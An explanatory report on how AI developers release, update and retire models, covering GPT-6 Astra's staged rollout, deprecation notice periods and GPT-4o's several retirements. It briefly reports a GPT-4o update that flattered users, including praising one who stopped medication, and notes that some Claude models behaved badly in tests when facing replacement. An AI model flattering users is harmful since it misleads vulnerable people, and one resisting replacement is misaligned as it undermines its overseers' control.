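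Fixed release dates also delay models that are ready. If models are equally likely to be ready on any day, each one waits on average half the interval between release dates, which is about 15 days with monthly releases and 45 with quarterly ones. OpenAI's typical gap between main models in 2026 was 56 days, so a quarterly calendar would often delay a model by more than half that gap.

No rival can patch Windows before Microsoft does, but a company that knew OpenAI's launch date could release its own model first. Developers could prevent this by agreeing on a shared calendar of launch dates, but such an agreement between competitors might break competition law.

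Early notice also moves share prices, as it did with Mythos Preview. People briefed privately could trade on the information, which is a reason to tell everyone at once, as statistical offices do. But a limited preview deliberately gives some organisations information and access before others, so a developer that offers one can't fully follow that practice.

Microsoft gives selected security companies details of software flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that their products can recognise attacks. These details can leak. In August 2025, Microsoft restricted this access for some Chinese companies after investigating whether a leak had helped hackers attack SharePoint servers. A developer that briefs hundreds of partners on a new model also risks leaks.

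### GPT-6 Astra and "the coming days"

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra caused trouble that a clearer announcement could have avoided. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 3 September 2026 say that the model would go to certain organisations first, with wider access "over the coming days". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the wider release would include ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and developers who use the API. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to give businesses time to address vulnerabilities.

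Nobody outside OpenAI knew how long "the coming days" would be. Pro subscribers, who pay the most, were used to getting new models on launch day, and Free Press Journal reported that they flooded the staff's launch posts with complaints. On 4 September, Sam Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout and said he hoped people could use Astra over the weekend but couldn't promise it.

Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* reports that paying users got one usage reset as compensation for each day without Astra, counting from 3 September. They could save the resets for later, but they couldn't buy credits to shorten the wait. A spokesperson gave limited computing capacity as one reason for the staged release, since Astra was a very large model.

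OpenAI had opened Astra to all its paying plans by 7 September, though some individuals were still waiting nearly a week later. A dispute about what Plus subscribers had been promised lasted longer. OpenAI had announced Astra for "all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business, and Enterprise users", but Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, got it in only two of the three parts ChatGPT then had: Work, for longer tasks that an agent carries out, and Codex, for programming. Individuals who wanted it in Chat, the part for conversation, had to buy a Pro plan, which started at $100 a month and allowed 50 Astra messages a week in Chat.

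In *Clarification Needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one subscriber objected that many customers kept years of conversations, memories and projects in Chat. For them, access through Work meant moving to a different product. Others disagreed about whether Astra would reach Chat for Plus later, and one had asked OpenAI's support service without getting an answer.

The complaint was fair because, although the announcement was literally true, most people would have expected the model to appear where they normally used ChatGPT. OpenAI largely answered the question on 7 October, 34 days after the launch, when it gave Plus subscribers the cheaper GPT-6 Sol in Chat and kept Astra for the Pro option.

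That October announcement was much clearer. OpenAI named the day each group would start to get access and the model each plan would use. Competitors would have learned almost nothing from the same details in September, because Astra was already public. Capacity and safety checks may have made an exact date impossible, but OpenAI could have given a latest date for each plan and certainly could have explained which parts of ChatGPT each plan covered.

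The harm was small compared with a withdrawal. Astra's subscribers waited for something new, and they kept the models they already had.

### Fixed versions and silent updates

API customers can often choose between a fixed version of a model and an alias. A fixed version usually has a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and should keep the same weights until the developer retires it. An alias is a general name that the developer can redirect to a newer model. Google Cloud describes aliases that update automatically to the latest stable version.

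Customers who use an alias get improvements without doing any work, but their product can behave differently overnight. A fixed version lets them choose when to change, at least until its retirement date. People who use a chatbot through its website generally can't stay on a particular version, and may not know that the model behind a familiar name has changed.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* recounts an example that CNN reported. When a user wrote about stopping medication and having a spiritual awakening, the model answered that it was "so proud" of them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later acknowledged that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

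A dated announcement of the update would have helped users and businesses connect the strange answers to a new version. It would not have made the update safe on its own, because OpenAI hadn't recognised the problem. A short preview for volunteers might have exposed the flattery before the update reached everyone.

The Future Society, a research organisation, also analysed 143 published lists of changes from five developers, covering October 2023 to January 2025. It found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on safety or security. The first category is broad. It includes new features and platforms, such as the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones, and counts updates whether or not they caused harm. The method also misses changes that developers did not record, which give customers the least warning.

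Updated models scored noticeably higher on standard tests than their first releases. Accuracy rose by 10.2% on average on graduate-level questions and by 32.3% on mathematical reasoning. These gains are a good reason to update models, but they also show that two versions sold under one name can differ considerably.

The API can change even when a customer keeps using the same version of a model. In an API version dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed three settings that customers had used to control how varied a model's answers were. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request that still includes one now returns an error. Older versions of the API accept the settings for older models, but newer models accept only the default values. A company that switches to a newer model by changing only the model's name may therefore break its software.

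### How much notice a retirement gets

Developers call the announcement of a retirement a *deprecation*. A deprecated model normally keeps working until its retirement date, after which requests fail. OpenAI has the longest stated minimum notice of the three leading companies. The Google column below covers its cloud service Vertex AI as of May 2026, and the other two columns cover the companies' APIs in late 2026.

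| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | None stated |
| When customers learn the date | When OpenAI announces the retirement | When Anthropic announces the retirement; before that, they know an earliest possible date | After the next stable version comes out |
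| Access before retirement | Continues until the shutdown date | Continues until the retirement date | New users lose access one month before |
| Stated exception | Safety or compliance concerns | None | None |

OpenAI doesn't always give the minimum notice set out in its policy. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would leave the API on 14 January 2027. That is 92 days' notice, about half the minimum for generally available models, and OpenAI lists no safety or compliance reason. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

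Anthropic's minimum used to be much longer. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months for most models, plus a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. By October 2025, the minimum in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* was 60 days. The company's own list of retirements suggests that the practice changed in the summer of 2025:

| Retirement announced | Models | Notice |
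|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Claude 2, Claude 2.1, Claude Sonnet 3 | 181 days |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 3 | 189 days |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 76 days |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 114 days |
| December 2025 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 62 days |
| February to November 2026 | Six models in five announcements | 60 to 62 days |

Anthropic sets a model's earliest possible retirement date a year after release, so customers who adopted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 know they can keep it until at least June 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5 remained available after its earliest date passed in October 2026, but its users now have only the promise of 60 days' notice.

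Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number on offer. That number is about the release rate multiplied by how long each model stays available. A company that releases a model every 30 days and keeps each for 420 days has to serve 14 at once, or seven if it releases one every 60 days. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic listed 16 active models and two deprecated ones that customers could still use.

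That argument better explains why companies retire models quickly than why they give short notice. Anthropic could have announced Claude Sonnet 4.5's retirement four months earlier and still switched it off on the same day. A short notice period mainly lets the company change its plans, for example if a replacement arrives late.

Google's retirement dates have become more favourable to customers but harder to plan around. In May 2025, Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* stated that a stable model typically came with a retirement date at release. By May 2026, Google Cloud was announcing the date only after it released the next stable version. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's *Gemini deprecations* gave June 2026 as the earliest shutdown date in its developer API, while Google Cloud later gave October 2026 for its own service. In September, Google limited the 2.5 models in the developer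 API to people who had already used them, but said the models were "not deprecated" and would run until further notice. Existing customers can therefore keep using them, but have no shutdown date to plan for.

OpenAI has also announced a retirement without saying when it will happen. On 11 September 2026, it told ChatGPT users that it planned to retire custom GPTs, the tailored chatbots that customers build, and move them to another format. Users can start listing the GPTs they depend on, but they can't schedule the move until OpenAI gives a date.

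OpenAI emails notices to customers who are actively using a model. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its own API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to look up the dates, because some platforms set their own schedules. In *Clarification needed*, a customer who had received OpenAI's notice about a dated version of GPT-5 mini couldn't tell whether the general name would keep working. OpenAI's current list includes both names, which resolves the question.

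### The several endings of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT without giving users time to switch. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o and its warmer manner. Futurism reported that Altman restored it for paying subscribers within roughly a day. A week later, he told The Verge that OpenAI had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" and had learned a lesson about changing a product overnight for so many users.

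OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it still had the model and ran it on its own servers. The reversal also shows that OpenAI could have offered both models for a few months instead of removing the old one immediately, although Altman said at the time that the company had run out of the chips it needed.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style. More notice would have given them that time, but people who valued the model for itself would still have had nothing equivalent to move to.

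Altman had assured users that they would get ample notice before any later retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is hard to call ample notice, although users had reason to think after the events of August that the model would probably be retired eventually.

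OpenAI justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The percentage understates the model's use among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If 5% of ChatGPT users paid, for example, about 2% of those customers were using GPT-4o every day. Some GPT-4o users objected that its successor had extra safeguards that discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model.

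OpenAI gave GPT-4o users very different amounts of notice, depending on how they used the model. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the later retirement date for business customers, and *Deprecations* covers the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT.

| Who used GPT-4o | Announcement | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users at the GPT-5 launch | 7 August 2025 | The same day, then restored for paying users | None |
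| API customers using the ChatGPT version | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| Paying ChatGPT users | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers with custom GPTs | 29 January 2026 | 3 April 2026 | Up to 64 days |
| API customers using dated versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

OpenAI's later models follow the same pattern. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, 118 days after its release, but API customers can use it until April 2027. Similarly, Hong reported in *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would disappear from the Claude app's menu on 15 May 2026. It stayed in the API until 30 November.

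The difference is reasonable because a business may have software that stops working when a model retires, while a person in a chat window can usually switch to another model. But this reasoning is weaker for people who have built a long creative project or a daily routine around one model.

### What Anthropic keeps after retirement

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models. Customers can't use a model after it retires, but because Anthropic keeps the weights, it could bring the model back. The company hopes to make past models available again at some point but has not set a date.

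Anthropic gives several reasons for taking model retirement seriously. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can no longer repeat or extend earlier experiments on it once it is gone. Anthropic also sees possible risks to safety and to the models' welfare. Some Claude models have behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic thinks it could reduce this risk by handling retirements in ways a model is less likely to find concerning. It also interviews models before retiring them, as Hong describes.

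Ordinary users get less practical help. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* reminds people that the company has deprecated most models about a year after release. This is useful to someone forming a habit around a new model, but few people are likely to read a support page before forming one.

### The cost of changing models

Few independent figures exist for what a model change costs customers, but the best evidence shows how easily a change can break their software. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version added formatting marks around its code. The newer model was not necessarily worse at programming, but a company whose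 software ran the answers automatically would have had to find and fix the fault.

OpenAI recommends that customers run typical requests through both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and price before switching. Customers also have to decide which requests are typical and whether any different answers are worse.

Suppose a company uses a model for 20 tasks, and each takes one employee three working days to retest and adjust, for a total of 60 working days. Six months' notice gives the company about 130 working days, so one employee could finish in time. Sixty days' notice gives it about 43, so it would have to take a second employee off other projects or leave some tasks untested.

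Regulated firms have less flexibility, since many banks validate even their highest-risk models only every two years. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired 14 months after release, so a bank on that schedule would have had to replace it before its first routine validation was due.

The price of a replacement model can matter to customers as much as the work of testing it. In *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a customer had planned an application around Gemini 2.0 Flash because it was cheap. After a break in the project, the customer discovered that the model had two months left and worried that its replacement would cost many times more. Someone replied that the customer didn't need to move to the expensive Pro model. The earliest retirement date had been public, but the customer had missed it, so longer notice would probably have helped only if somebody had kept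 checking.

Customers who have fine-tuned a model face even more work, because OpenAI retires fine-tuned versions along with the model they started from. A company with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it on 14 January 2027. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning platform to new training jobs on 6 January, so the company would have to train any replacement there before then. OpenAI announced the platform's closure in May 2026, eight months ahead, but didn't announce GPT-4.1's retirement until October. A customer who learned of the retirement the day it was announced had 84 days to train a replacement on the platform, or 92 days to get a model without fine-tuning to do the same job.
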